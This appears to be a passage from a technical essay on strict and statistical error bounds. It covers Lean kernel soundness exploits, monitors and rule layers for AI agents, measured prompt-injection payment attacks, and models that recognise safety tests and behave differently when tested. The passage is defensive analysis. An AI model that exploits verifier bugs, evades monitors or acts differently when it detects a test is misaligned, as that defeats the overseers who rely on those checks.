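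The last fault was in the runtime, which counts how many parts of a program are using each object to know when to free its memory. The counter had 32 bits, and an attacker could force it past its maximum, so that it started again from a low number. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, the runtime could then free an object that the kernel was still using. An attacker could use this to make the kernel accept a proof of False, even if the logic and the kernel's own code were correct. Kernels that did not use Lean's runtime were unaffected.

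The September release fixed all three. It also required a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in older versions could produce unsound results in rare cases. Lean's soundness again depended on supporting software, this time on code that its developers hadn't written.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another runtime fault. While testing a method of code review with GPT-5.6, the security company found an error in the function that extracts part of a text. The error let a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem get the check marks that normally indicate success in Lean's editor. Lean lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, and the false result came from that code, not from a bug in the kernel. This shortcut adds an axiom to the list of those a theorem depends on, so a reader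 who prints the list can see that the proof relies on trusting the compiler. Comparator would refuse such a proof unless the user had permitted that axiom.

### Kernels with proofs of their own

Fixing bugs one at a time doesn't show that none remain. Testing a kernel, like testing a language model, can miss the inputs that cause errors. A proof about the kernel's code can cover all inputs.

Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, first tried to build a checker that would justify each of its own steps in set theory. He explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that the extra work made it too slow. He then supervised Claude as it built con-leche, a kernel written in Lean, together with a proof that covers every input in advance.

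de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, states what Claude proved. Whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, that collection has a model in set theory, meaning an interpretation in which all of it holds. False holds in no interpretation, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it, provided that the set theory is consistent and the program runs as written. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof. It costs no speed either, since con-leche needs only 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel to check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

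Relying on the proof about con-leche is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked that proof. If the kernel still has a bug, it could in principle have accepted a faulty proof. But the known bugs required inputs designed to exploit them, so an honest attempt to verify con-leche would be unlikely to trigger one.

The proof about con-leche covers only its source code, so users still have to trust Lean's compiler and runtime. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for proving properties of Rust programs, to show that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A bug in Lean's memory management might make con-leche give a wrong result, but it would be very unlikely to cause the same error in con-ron, which has a different compiler and runtime.

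Lean's October release includes both, along with nanoda and lean4lean. A single command exports a proof and rechecks it with the official kernel inside a sandbox. Users previously had to arrange this isolation themselves. A stricter "paranoid" setting runs all four additional kernels, plus a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory. De Moura warns that external checking does not yet scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

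### How reliable accepted proofs are

Despite the faults found in 2026, Lean may still accept false theorems only very rarely. According to the September release notes, Selsam's three attacks needed deliberately constructed inputs, so they don't threaten people who check only their own work. Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being explicitly asked to. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) said that misleading AI proofs that exploit Lean's quirks were rare so far, and that many bad proofs don't compile.

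This is evidence for a rate bound on proofs from the people and AI models who have submitted them so far. Training a model to get proofs accepted, or offering a prize for accepted proofs, changes that distribution. In those uses, the stronger argument is that a false proof has to pass several different kernels. Kumar's disproof needed two bugs that worked together, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. An attacker now also has to get past con-leche and con-ron, and has to find a fault outside the part of the system that the correctness proofs cover. The more often kernels share faults, as nanoda and the official kernel did in August, the less an additional kernel reduces the probability of error.

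When Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the Lean community used con-leche to check it.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Checking a proof with more kernels cannot reveal that the theorem differs from what its author intended. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers" a, b and c, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. People would soon notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous because the proof could succeed and leave the mistake unnoticed.

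Karazoupis made such a mistake on purpose in December, in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Goldbach conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For even numbers n from 6 upwards, Karazoupis required two odd primes p and q with (p + q) − n = 0, instead of p + q = n. The two equations are equivalent for ordinary integers. In Lean, however, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so the first equation holds whenever p + q is at most n.

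The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the formal condition for every n. For n = 20, the difference 6 − 20 becomes 0, although 3 + 3 is not 20. All six kernel checks in the online version of comparator correctly accepted the proof, because the formal statement is true. When Karazoupis tested the pair on 999,998 even numbers, it gave the wrong sum for every one except 6. Testing a few known cases is an easy way to catch this type of mistake.

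Comparator's documentation warns of a similar problem with challenges that let the solver fill in a definition. Suppose the solver must supply a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and the intended answer is "true" or "false". A solver could answer with the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one line. The documentation therefore says that someone must always review the definitions that solvers provide.

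The Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics, recommends asking four questions when Lean is reported to have checked a theorem: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether the proof uses only accepted axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof. A computer can answer the last three, but it may need to be a large one. The blog's author ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only on a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

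The first question is the hardest to settle. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model. According to the blog, 290 theorems among them have Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. In one of these cases, the paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an open problem in algebra since 1960, but the main theorem in the accompanying code is only a corollary from the paper, so the kernel has not confirmed the conjecture itself.

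Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies the four questions to 26 Lean files behind the website's own claims. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 of the published descriptions claimed more than the files proved. The newest version of Lean failed to compile two of the files, and for eight theorems it listed an axiom that the published descriptions had left out. The axiom appeared because Lean's library had replaced one supporting proof with another that used it, though the theorems had not changed.

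Even an expert may struggle to check a statement that rests on many new definitions. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently needs over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom Math used AI to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code define the terms in its main theorem, and the Xena Project's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the lines defining the 26 exceptional groups. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. This makes sense for a complete list of groups, since a mistake in one entry would probably make the theorem false and impossible to prove. A proof would not be similar evidence for Karazoupis's statement, because the error there makes the statement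 easy to prove.

### The dispute over translation

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that checking an AI's Lean translation of a written proof may provide no confidence at all in the original. An AI that must produce code Lean accepts can replace a faulty argument with a different one without saying so. In one of their examples, OpenAI announced that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up", or become infinite in a finite time. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof, and Bastounis and colleagues show that the two do not correspond.

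Whether this matters depends on whether the target quantity is the truth of the theorem or the validity of the written argument. Checking the theorem requires a faithful translation of its statement and the definitions it uses. Any proof of that statement that the kernel accepts is then enough, even if it has nothing in common with the written one. Checking the written argument requires a faithful translation of every step, which the kernel's acceptance doesn't guarantee. The mismatch in the Navier–Stokes case is therefore an objection to using the Lean code as a check on the paper's reasoning, but it doesn't refute the theorem that the code proves.

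Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general limit on automatic translation. Ordinary mathematical writing contains ambiguities, and they show that resolving them correctly in all cases is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so no automatic translator can be guaranteed to translate every text faithfully.

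This result concerns all possible texts, but most users need only one statement at a time. A mathematician who knows Lean can usually read a short statement and tell whether it is the intended one. People can also write the formal statement themselves before an AI starts on the proof, which is how comparator's challenge files work. They still have to get the statement right, but they don't depend on the AI to translate it.

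## Monitors of running systems: what can be judged without error

Unlike a proof checker, which has the whole proof before it returns a verdict, a monitor judges a run that is still going on, using a finite record of the events so far. The run could continue in many ways, so to avoid errors, the monitor can return a verdict only when every possible continuation would lead to the same one.

### What a finite record can settle

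Suppose an AI system must never delete the customer database. A deletion in the record proves a violation, because no later event can undo the violation. While the record contains no deletion, the monitor can't confirm that the rule holds for the whole run, since a deletion may still come. If the rule is instead "the backup eventually finishes", a finished backup confirms it, but no finite record can prove a violation, because the backup could still finish later.

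A rule is a safety property if every violation shows up in some finite record of the run, as with "X never happens". *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) calls a record definitive if the answer to whether the run satisfies the rule stays the same however the run continues. A monitor that returns "true" or "false" only on definitive records, and "undecided" on all others, never gives a wrong verdict.

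For some rules, such a monitor stays undecided forever. One example is "the server eventually acknowledges every request". After any record, the server could go on to acknowledge every request, which would satisfy the rule, or receive more requests and never acknowledge them, which would break it. Adding a deadline solves this problem by making the rule a safety property. If the rule is "the server acknowledges every request within 100 events", then 100 events after a request without an acknowledgement prove a violation.

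A property is monitorable if a monitor can reach a verdict on it, but definitions differ on how often this must be possible. Amjad and colleagues compare several. The weakest requires only that at least one record allows a verdict. A stricter one, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, requires that every record has some continuation that leads to a verdict. The rule "the second event is a restart, or backups keep happening forever" meets only the weak definition. If the second event is a restart, the monitor can return "true" at once. If it isn't, no later record can settle whether the rule holds.

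Every safety property meets the stricter definition. After any record, if some continuation breaks the rule, a finite record will show the violation. If no continuation breaks it, the monitor can already return "true".

*Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, extends the definition to monitors that receive only some of the events. The half-width test for yes-or-no quantities also applies to these monitors. If the record shows that a program opened a file, but not whether it read or wrote to it, the monitor can't determine whether the program followed the rule "never overwrite this file".

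### Policies that a monitor can enforce

Many monitors also prevent violations. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that check each step of a program and stop the program if the next step would break a policy. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor has to decide from the steps so far. It can't allow a violation that a later step might repair, because the program might end before that step.

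One of Schneider's examples is a policy that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". Reading a file moves it into the second state, and from then on it stops the program at any attempt to send. Another policy is that a seller who has received a payment must deliver. The monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver, but it can't guarantee delivery, because the seller may do nothing. A monitor that can hold back single actions could, for example, delay the payment until the record shows a delivery.

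A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for the printer" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it by stopping the printer's software, because the clock keeps running. It can enforce a limit of 60 program steps, because stopping the program also stops the count.

Rules about information flow are also difficult to monitor, because a single run doesn't show whether an output reveals a secret. That depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different. A monitor can still enforce a stricter policy, such as blocking all output after the program reads the secret. This is sound, but it also blocks harmless outputs.

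### A strict bound for a monitor that samples

A monitor of a physical quantity usually takes readings at intervals, so its record has gaps. Suppose the liquid in a tank must not exceed 100 °C. Its temperature rises by at most 2 °C a minute, a sensor reads it every 30 seconds, and the sensor errs by at most 0.5 °C. If the last reading was r, the true temperature at that moment was at most r + 0.5. It can have risen by at most 2 × 0.5 = 1 °C since then, so

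true temperature now ≤ r + 0.5 + 1 = r + 1.5.

An alarm that sounds at readings of 98.5 °C or more therefore sounds for every rise above 100 °C. After any reading below 98.5 °C, the true temperature stays below 100 °C until the next reading.

The 0.5 °C depends on the sensor alone. The 1 °C depends on the limit on how fast the temperature rises and the timing of the readings, so it fails if either assumption does. Suppose the last reading was 98.4 °C and the true temperature was 98.9 °C. If the temperature then rises by 5 °C a minute, it passes 100 °C after about 13 seconds and reaches 101.4 °C by the next reading, with no alarm in between. If the rise stays at 2 °C a minute but the sensor skips a reading, the temperature can reach 100.9 °C.

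The bound also applies only to the monitor's report. If the cooling system needs two minutes to stop the rise, the temperature can climb another 4 °C after the alarm, so the alarm would have to sound at 94.5 °C to keep the liquid below 100 °C.

The drawback is false alarms. A true temperature of 98 °C can give a reading of 98.5 °C and set off the alarm, even if the liquid would never have reached 100 °C. Reading the sensor every 5 seconds would allow a higher alarm threshold of about 99.3 °C. Even with continuous readings, the threshold could not go above 99.5 °C, because the sensor's error remains.

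### Why every relevant event must reach the monitor

A gap between two temperature readings is tolerable because the temperature can change only a little in that time. Most events in software have no such limit. A program can delete a database between two checks, so a monitor of deletions has to receive every attempted deletion before it takes effect.

Defining the actions a monitor must check is hard because a program may have many ways of doing the same thing. Schneider notes that the policy against sending after reading works only if "send" covers every way of sending a message, including those deep in the system. For example, a program might save a file to a folder that another program copies to the internet. If the definition of "send" omits this, the monitor can apply its rule perfectly and still miss the leak. The monitor must also be isolated from the program so that the program can't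 alter it or its records.

### Monitors that check assumptions

A second monitor can check some of the assumptions behind the first. In the temperature example, a reading should be at most 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 °C above the previous one. A larger jump proves that an assumption has failed, though not which one. Assumptions can also fail without causing a larger jump. Two readings can differ by only 2 °C when the true temperature has risen 3 °C in 30 seconds, and a short spike between readings may not appear in them at all.

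*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a general method for monitoring machines under software control. Engineers write a mathematical model of the controller and its physical surroundings, and prove that every run of the model is safe. A theorem prover then derives a monitor from the model. While the machine runs, the monitor checks whether the model could have produced the controller's latest decision and the latest change in the measurements. If so, the safety proof applies to the run so far; otherwise a fallback takes over, such as braking or closing a valve.

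The main example is a water tank with a controller that runs at least once every ε seconds. If the level is x and the maximum is m, the controller may choose an inflow of at most (m − x)/ε. If the tank has room for 5 litres and the next check could be 10 seconds away, the limit is half a litre a second. As with the temperature alarm, the margin has to cover any change that can happen before the next reading.

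The guarantee requires assuming a limit on how far the real machine can depart from the model. Without that assumption, the monitor still detects departures when it takes readings, but not between readings, and the fallback may start too late.

Timing matters more when monitoring machines than when monitoring software. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018), which adds sensor errors and imprecise actuators to the method, gives the example of a self-driving car that must stay at least a foot away from other cars. By the time a monitor finds the car closer than that, a collision may already be unavoidable, so the monitor has to check the stopping distance instead. It can replace a bad control decision before the decision takes effect, but it can detect an unexpected change in the surroundings only from later measurements. *On How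 to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) describes a model in which the controller has already taken an unsafe action by the time the monitor detects the broken assumption.

A monitor of assumptions improves the unconditional guarantee only for failures it detects in time. The probability of a large error is then at most the probability that an assumption fails unnoticed or too suddenly, rather than the probability that it fails at all. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the proofs to the program that runs on a robot. Safety then depends only on whether the physical environment fits the model, which the monitors check during operation.

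### Fixed rules and learned judgements for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by sending emails or changing customer records. Developers can require it to propose each action as a typed record, with a named action and arguments of fixed kinds, such as "refund, order 1182, 40 pounds". A program between the model and the tools checks the record before the tool runs. In *Agentao* (2026), the check is a fixed function of the tool, its arguments, the current state and the policy, and it returns "allow", "prompt" (ask a person) or "deny".

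Such a check can have a strict guarantee. If the policy limits refunds to 50 pounds and the program is correct, no larger refund gets through, whatever the model writes. But the guarantee covers only the action as recorded, so a refund of 40 pounds to the wrong customer also passes. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness", because a wrong or missing rule gives the same wrong decision every time.

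A learned classifier can address the question people care about more, whether an action is harmful, but its error rate can only be estimated, not strictly bounded. The same email can be harmless or harmful depending on who receives it and why, so the record of an action may not contain enough information to decide. Even when it does, there is no accepted formula for harm, so testers can only compare the classifier's outputs with people's judgements on examples.

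Some designs combine a language model with fixed rules. *ActGov* (2026) uses a language model to fill in certain fields of the record, such as whether an argument came from the user or from an untrusted email, and then applies fixed rules to make the decision. If the model fills in a field wrongly, even correct rules can produce the wrong decision.

*Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) treats a model's risk scores as noisy sensor readings and proves a guarantee that holds if their error is bounded. The reasoning is similar to that for the temperature alarm. But a manufacturer can bound the error of a thermometer by comparing it with a reference instrument across its whole range, and there is no comparable way to bound the error of harmfulness scores.

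### Trials of fixed rules between model and tools

*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) tested a layer of typed actions in a business application. The layer hides actions that the user has no permission for, checks the arguments, and asks for confirmation of sensitive steps. Each of 25 scenarios was run once with the layer and once with its main checks off. With those checks off, the agent made two harmful changes, both to the wrong client's records. The application's own checks did not block them because the user had permission, the workspace was right and the data were valid.

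The layer handled this problem by asking which client the user meant when several matched, but it did so in only three of four ambiguous cases. It also raised the number of completed tasks, partly because its error messages named the missing fields. People had to step in during 8 of the 25 scenarios with the layer and in none without it, so some of the improvement came from them. Sohail and Haider argue that one trial is enough for the permission check because fixed code gives the same result each time. That is true for the same input, but the faults in Lean's kernel show that code that applies fixed rules can fail on untried inputs.

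*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) monitors agents that can run any shell command. Because the text of a command may not reveal its effects, Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the program's requests to the operating system, and translates them into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as "copy" and "upload". It then applies fixed rules to determine whether to keep or discard the results. Labels on files carry information from one step to the next. For example, an agent may upload a public report, but after the agent copies a confidential inventory into the report, Tether blocks the same upload command.

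Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean that their rules guarantee seven properties for action sequences of any length, including that secret data never leave the local network. The proofs cover abstract actions, so the guarantee also depends on correctly translating the operating system's records into those actions. They checked this translation by testing. Tether cautiously assumes that if a program reads one file and then writes another, information has passed between them. It also blocks some ways of moving data that it can't trace.

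In replays of recorded runs, Tether blocked all 344 attacks. It also blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7 per cent), 50 of them because the agent edited a protected file without being asked. A language model that reviewed commands in the same runs blocked 91.6 per cent of the attacks and 9.7 per cent of the harmless runs, and its verdicts could change from one attempt to the next. When the model was also given Tether's rules, it blocked only 3.5 per cent of the harmless runs, fewer than Tether, but also only 89.2 per cent of the attacks.

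The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could model every action. According to Sistla and colleagues, 28.2 per cent of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1 per cent in the other require someone or something to judge the content, for example when an agent puts malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit. They also used benchmark runs to refine the rules, so false alarms may be more common on new tasks.

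Companies usually have their rules only as written policies. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to turn a policy into fixed rules before the agent starts work. Many of the first drafts were unusable. For example, the instruction to authenticate users before any action became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform authentication. Simple automatic checks repaired or rejected 37 per cent of the draft rules for an airline and 13 per cent of those for a retailer.

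Yu and colleagues then counted how many of the agent's changes to records broke a hand-written version of the policy. Some violations remained, presumably because the compiled rules missed or weakened some clauses. In the airline test, the agent also made only 116 changes instead of 353.

Another test applied a bank's policy to an agent that read documents containing an attacker's instructions. The policy let the agent pay only accounts that the user had named or paid before. It blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but it also blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. In 8 of the 288 attacks, the agent made the injected payment to an account that the user had paid before, which the policy allows.

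For comparison, Yu and colleagues ran Progent, a 2025 system that writes new rules for each task. Most of its failures were on requests that don't name the recipient, such as "pay the bill, like last month". They also cite results for FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). Its rules can depend on earlier events and on other agents' actions.

| System | Trials | Result | Effect on useful work |
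|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded autonomy | 25 scenarios, one trial each | Harmful changes fell from 2 to 0 | Completed tasks rose from 17 to 23; time per action rose from about 4.5 to 6 seconds |
| Tether | 344 attacks, 1,590 harmless runs | Blocked every attack | Blocked 4.7% of harmless runs |
| NOMOS, airline | 353 changes without rules, 116 with | Violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% | Task success rose |
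| NOMOS, retail | 611 changes without rules, 582 with | Violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9% | No drop in task success |
| NOMOS, banking | 288 attacks | Successful attacks fell from 46.5% to 0% | Success on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8% |
| Progent, banking | 288 attacks | Successful attacks fell from 46.5% to 5.6% | Success on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 62.5% |
| FORGE | 90 trials of six selected tasks | Passed trials rose from 52 to 88 | Included in the result |

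The banking figures for ordinary work come from only 16 tasks, and the drop under NOMOS is small enough to be due to chance. The effect of such systems on ordinary work also varies with the model. Yu and colleagues report that CaMeL, another system from 2025, lowered task success by 3 to 32 percentage points across six model configurations.

Fixed rules can also make an agent more useful. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), Yu and colleagues report that an airline agent's task success rose from 29.6 to 42 per cent after they placed hand-written checks in front of its tools. A forbidden change to a booking can make the task impossible to complete, so blocking the change gives the agent a chance to find a permitted solution.

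## Stating the conditions of fair use

A strict bound holds only within its admissible set, so whoever publishes the bound has to state what the set contains. An instrument is in fair use when people apply it to the kind of object, in the range and by the procedure that the bound covers, and when the object behaves as it would if nobody were measuring it. Legal metrology, which deals with instruments regulated by law, has included such conditions for decades.

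### The rule on permissible error

OIML's *Legal qualification of measuring instruments* (1979) treats the limit on an instrument's error and the conditions for meeting that limit as parts of one requirement. So does the European Union's *Directive 2014/32/EU* (2014), which covers instruments such as water meters, gas meters and taximeters. It requires an instrument to keep within its maximum permissible error "under rated operating conditions and in the absence of a disturbance". *Directive (EU) 2026/706* (2026) extended the rule to chargers for electric cars and dispensers for compressed gas without changing it. Great Britain's *Essential Requirements and Applicable Conformity Assessment Procedures* (2020) has the same wording.

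An influence quantity is anything other than the target quantity that affects the reading, such as temperature, vibration or mains voltage. The rated operating conditions give ranges for the target quantity and for influence quantities. An influence quantity is a disturbance if it has no rated range, or if it lies outside its rated range but within wider limits that the rules set.

*The Measuring Instruments (Non-Prescribed Instruments) Regulations 2006* (2006), British rules since replaced, allowed a water meter to err by up to 2 per cent on cold water at ordinary flows and up to 5 per cent at very low flows. They set a separate requirement for electromagnetic disturbances, during which the meter's reading could change only by a small fixed amount, unless the reading took a form that nobody could mistake for a valid result.

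Manufacturers also have to state the surroundings they designed the instrument for. The mildest vibration class covers places with slamming doors, the next covers places near heavy machines or passing vehicles, and the harshest covers instruments mounted directly on machines. A shopkeeper can tell which class applies without measuring any vibration.

However, unless the rules for a particular instrument differ, the official tests vary one influence quantity at a time and keep the others close to a reference value. Suppose a scale is allowed an error of up to 0.4 g, heat causes an error of up to 0.3 g, and a sloping counter causes up to 0.2 g. The scale passes both tests, but its error can reach 0.5 g on a hot day on a sloping counter, even if both conditions are within their rated ranges. A strict bound has to cover such combinations, so it needs an error budget as well as the tests.

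### Wear, misuse and bias

Instruments drift with age, so the law often allows them a larger error in use than when new. WELMEC's *Elements for deciding the appropriate level of confidence in regulated measurements* (2006), a guide from the association of Europe's legal metrology authorities, explains that for shop scales the limit in service is twice the limit for new instruments. For many other types, national authorities set the limit in service, traditionally also at twice the limit for new instruments. They also decide how much time may pass between checks. A bound on the error of a scale in use therefore has to include the date of its last check as a condition.

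An inspector's measurement also has some error. WELMEC recommends that inspectors ignore the uncertainty of their test equipment if it is at most a third of the permissible error. For a petrol pump with a limit of 0.5 per cent, they can ignore an uncertainty of up to 0.17 percentage points. A pump that is actually 0.6 per cent out could therefore show an error of 0.49 per cent and pass. WELMEC considers this acceptable in trade, but not necessarily in court cases or medicine.

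Under the British and EU rules, designers must allow for "foreseeable misuse" and must not make unreasonable demands of the user. Suppose a scale is accurate only when nobody leans on the counter. A manual could state this condition, and the error bound would then be true, but at a busy market stall people would lean on the counter many times a day. It would be better to redesign the scale, or to derive a larger bound that allows for leaning.

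People can also exploit an instrument without breaking any of its conditions. WELMEC describes the risk that a petrol station will get a repair company to adjust its pumps in the seller's favour, but within the permitted error. If every pump overstates the amount by 0.5 per cent, a station that sells 4 million litres a year charges for about 20,000 litres that it never delivers. A strict bound on each error does not ensure that the errors average out, so someone who adds up many readings also needs a condition on bias. Under the 2026 directive, devices that determine the energy content of gas must not systematically favour any party.

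### How often instruments break the rule

WELMEC acknowledges that authorities can't always guarantee that a particular instrument conforms, and advises them to set an acceptable rate of non-conformity. In its example, petrol pumps have a limit of 0.5 per cent in service. Inspections found 96 per cent of the meters within the limit and nearly all the others within 1 per cent. The inspectors did not order any pump out of use for exceeding the limit. They also found that 1.1 per cent had a broken seal that nobody had reported.

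For a driver who picks one of these pumps at random, the legal limit works as a rate bound with ε = 0.5 per cent and δ of about 0.04, but a driver who always uses the same pump may get an error above the limit every time.

The acceptable rate depends on the use. In trade, authorities can weigh the cost of more inspections against the money that customers lose. In speeding and drink-driving cases, WELMEC would accept a non-conforming measurement only if the error favours the accused. This standard is stricter, but setting it doesn't prove that the instruments meet it.

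### Listing the conditions

The designer of a new instrument can write its conditions of fair use by listing the range, the object, the environment, the procedure, the user and the behaviour of the thing measured. For each one, the designer should also work out how a failure would show. The table does this for a greengrocer's scale and for a test suite that estimates how often a language model gives harmful answers.

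| Condition | Scale | Sign of failure | Test suite | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Loads up to 10 kg | Overload message | Prompts like those in the log | New prompts cover other topics |
| Object | Goods at rest on the pan | Display keeps changing | One version of the model | Version number changes |
| Environment | Level counter, −10 to 40 °C | Spirit level, thermometer | Same settings and tools as in use | Configuration files differ |
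| Procedure | Scale set to zero before weighing | Empty pan does not read zero | Random draw, correct grading | Regrading gives other marks |
| User | Staff who know how to deduct the bag | Customer gets another result at home | Testers who know how to use the model well | Other testers get more out of it |
| Behaviour | Apples weigh the same when nobody weighs them | None needed | Model answers testers as it answers users | Often none |

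A condition is most useful if the instrument itself can detect when the condition is not met. Under the 2026 directive, a device that determines the energy content of gas must detect when it is outside its operating range and record that the value is not relevant.

### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its launch sequence, after its engineers had reused software outside the range in which it was safe. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the accident to two identical instruments that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Their software, almost the same as on Ariane 4, converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767.

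Engineers had identified seven variables that might be too large for such a conversion. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent. They reasoned that these three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of the horizontal-velocity variable on Ariane 4, whose flight path kept it below the limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number overflowed.

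The software responded to the overflow by shutting the computer down. The backup had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The active instrument then sent diagnostic data, which the rocket's main computer treated as flight data, swinging the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The British rule for water meters was meant to prevent this kind of mistake by requiring that a disturbed reading not look like a valid one.

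The claim that the variable could not overflow was a strict bound that held on Ariane 4's flight path. But it had not been properly derived, because the engineers had not fully analysed which values the variable could take after lift-off. The source code contained no justification for leaving the variable unprotected, and outside reviewers had little chance of noticing the assumption. The project partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the instrument's specification.

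That omission also affected the tests. Engineers tested the instrument in harsher conditions than they expected on Ariane 5, but never against the rocket's flight path. When they simulated complete flights, they replaced the two instruments with software models. The board concluded that including the real instruments could have revealed the fault.

The faulty calculation wasn't needed. It was part of a program that aligned the instrument before launch, and the program kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off only because Ariane 4 had needed that to cope with late holds in the countdown.

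The board recommended that engineers find every implicit assumption in the software about the values it receives, and check each one against the restrictions on the equipment's use. It also wanted every mission-critical device to have a declaration of its limitations. A single line giving the highest horizontal velocity the instrument could handle would have let someone compare that limit with Ariane 5's flight path.

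### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Unlike the Ariane 5 failure, in which the instrument left its range, the Volkswagen diesel case involved an object that changed its behaviour when it was tested. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in the cars detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The first notice of violation, in September 2015, covered four-cylinder diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

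A laboratory's gas analysers could be perfectly accurate in such a test and still give a false picture of the car's emissions on the road. If q_test is what the car emits in the test and q_use is what it emits in normal driving, the error in the reading r is

r − q_use = (r − q_test) + (q_test − q_use).

Calibrating the analysers can bound r − q_test, the error in measuring emissions during the test, but it has no effect on q_test − q_use, the difference between emissions in the test and on the road. If a car emits 1 unit in the test and 40 on the road, even a perfect analyser gives a reading 39 units below the car's emissions on the road.

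Software can easily recognise a test that always follows the same procedure. In response, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add evaluations designed to look for software that does this, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*.

### Matching an AI evaluation to the model's use

The formula for the cars also applies to AI models, and q_test can differ from q_use without deception. Users may write prompts on subjects the test left out. The developer may update the model after the test or give it new tools. Users may also work harder than the testers did to get good results. For example, better scaffolding and extra attempts greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's score for exploiting software flaws.

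Repeated attempts alone can greatly increase the chance of success. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5 per cent of independent attempts, and the testers allow one attempt. A user who can check the result and try 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success.

The stated conditions of an AI evaluation should include the model's version and settings, its tools, the source of the prompts, the number of attempts, and any extra training or scaffolding. To claim that a model can't do something, testers have to try at least as hard as the people the claim is meant to cover. A developer can enforce some of these conditions in software, for example by fixing the version and the list of tools. It can't control future prompts, so it has to compare new prompts with the tested ones from time to time.

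### Models that recognise tests

A model can also behave differently because it recognises a test. Suppose two versions of a model get the same score on the same safety tests, but the newer version recognises tests more often. In deployment, the newer version might behave as well as the older one, or it might behave worse and match the older one's score only because it behaves better when it recognises a test.

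A model that recognises a test does not break the conditions of fair use if it behaves as it would in use. Let g be the share of prompts on which its behaviour differs between the test and use. Suppose testers run the model on every prompt in a log and grade all the answers correctly. The share of harmful answers in the test then differs from the share in use by at most g. If g is at most 0.02 and the testers find no harmful answers, at most 2 per cent of the answers to those prompts in use are harmful. If g could be anything up to 1, the test gives no bound.

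An upper limit for g is hard to find. Testers can count how often a model writes that it might be in a test, but a model might notice a test without mentioning it. The count can also overestimate g, because a model that mentions the test may still behave normally.

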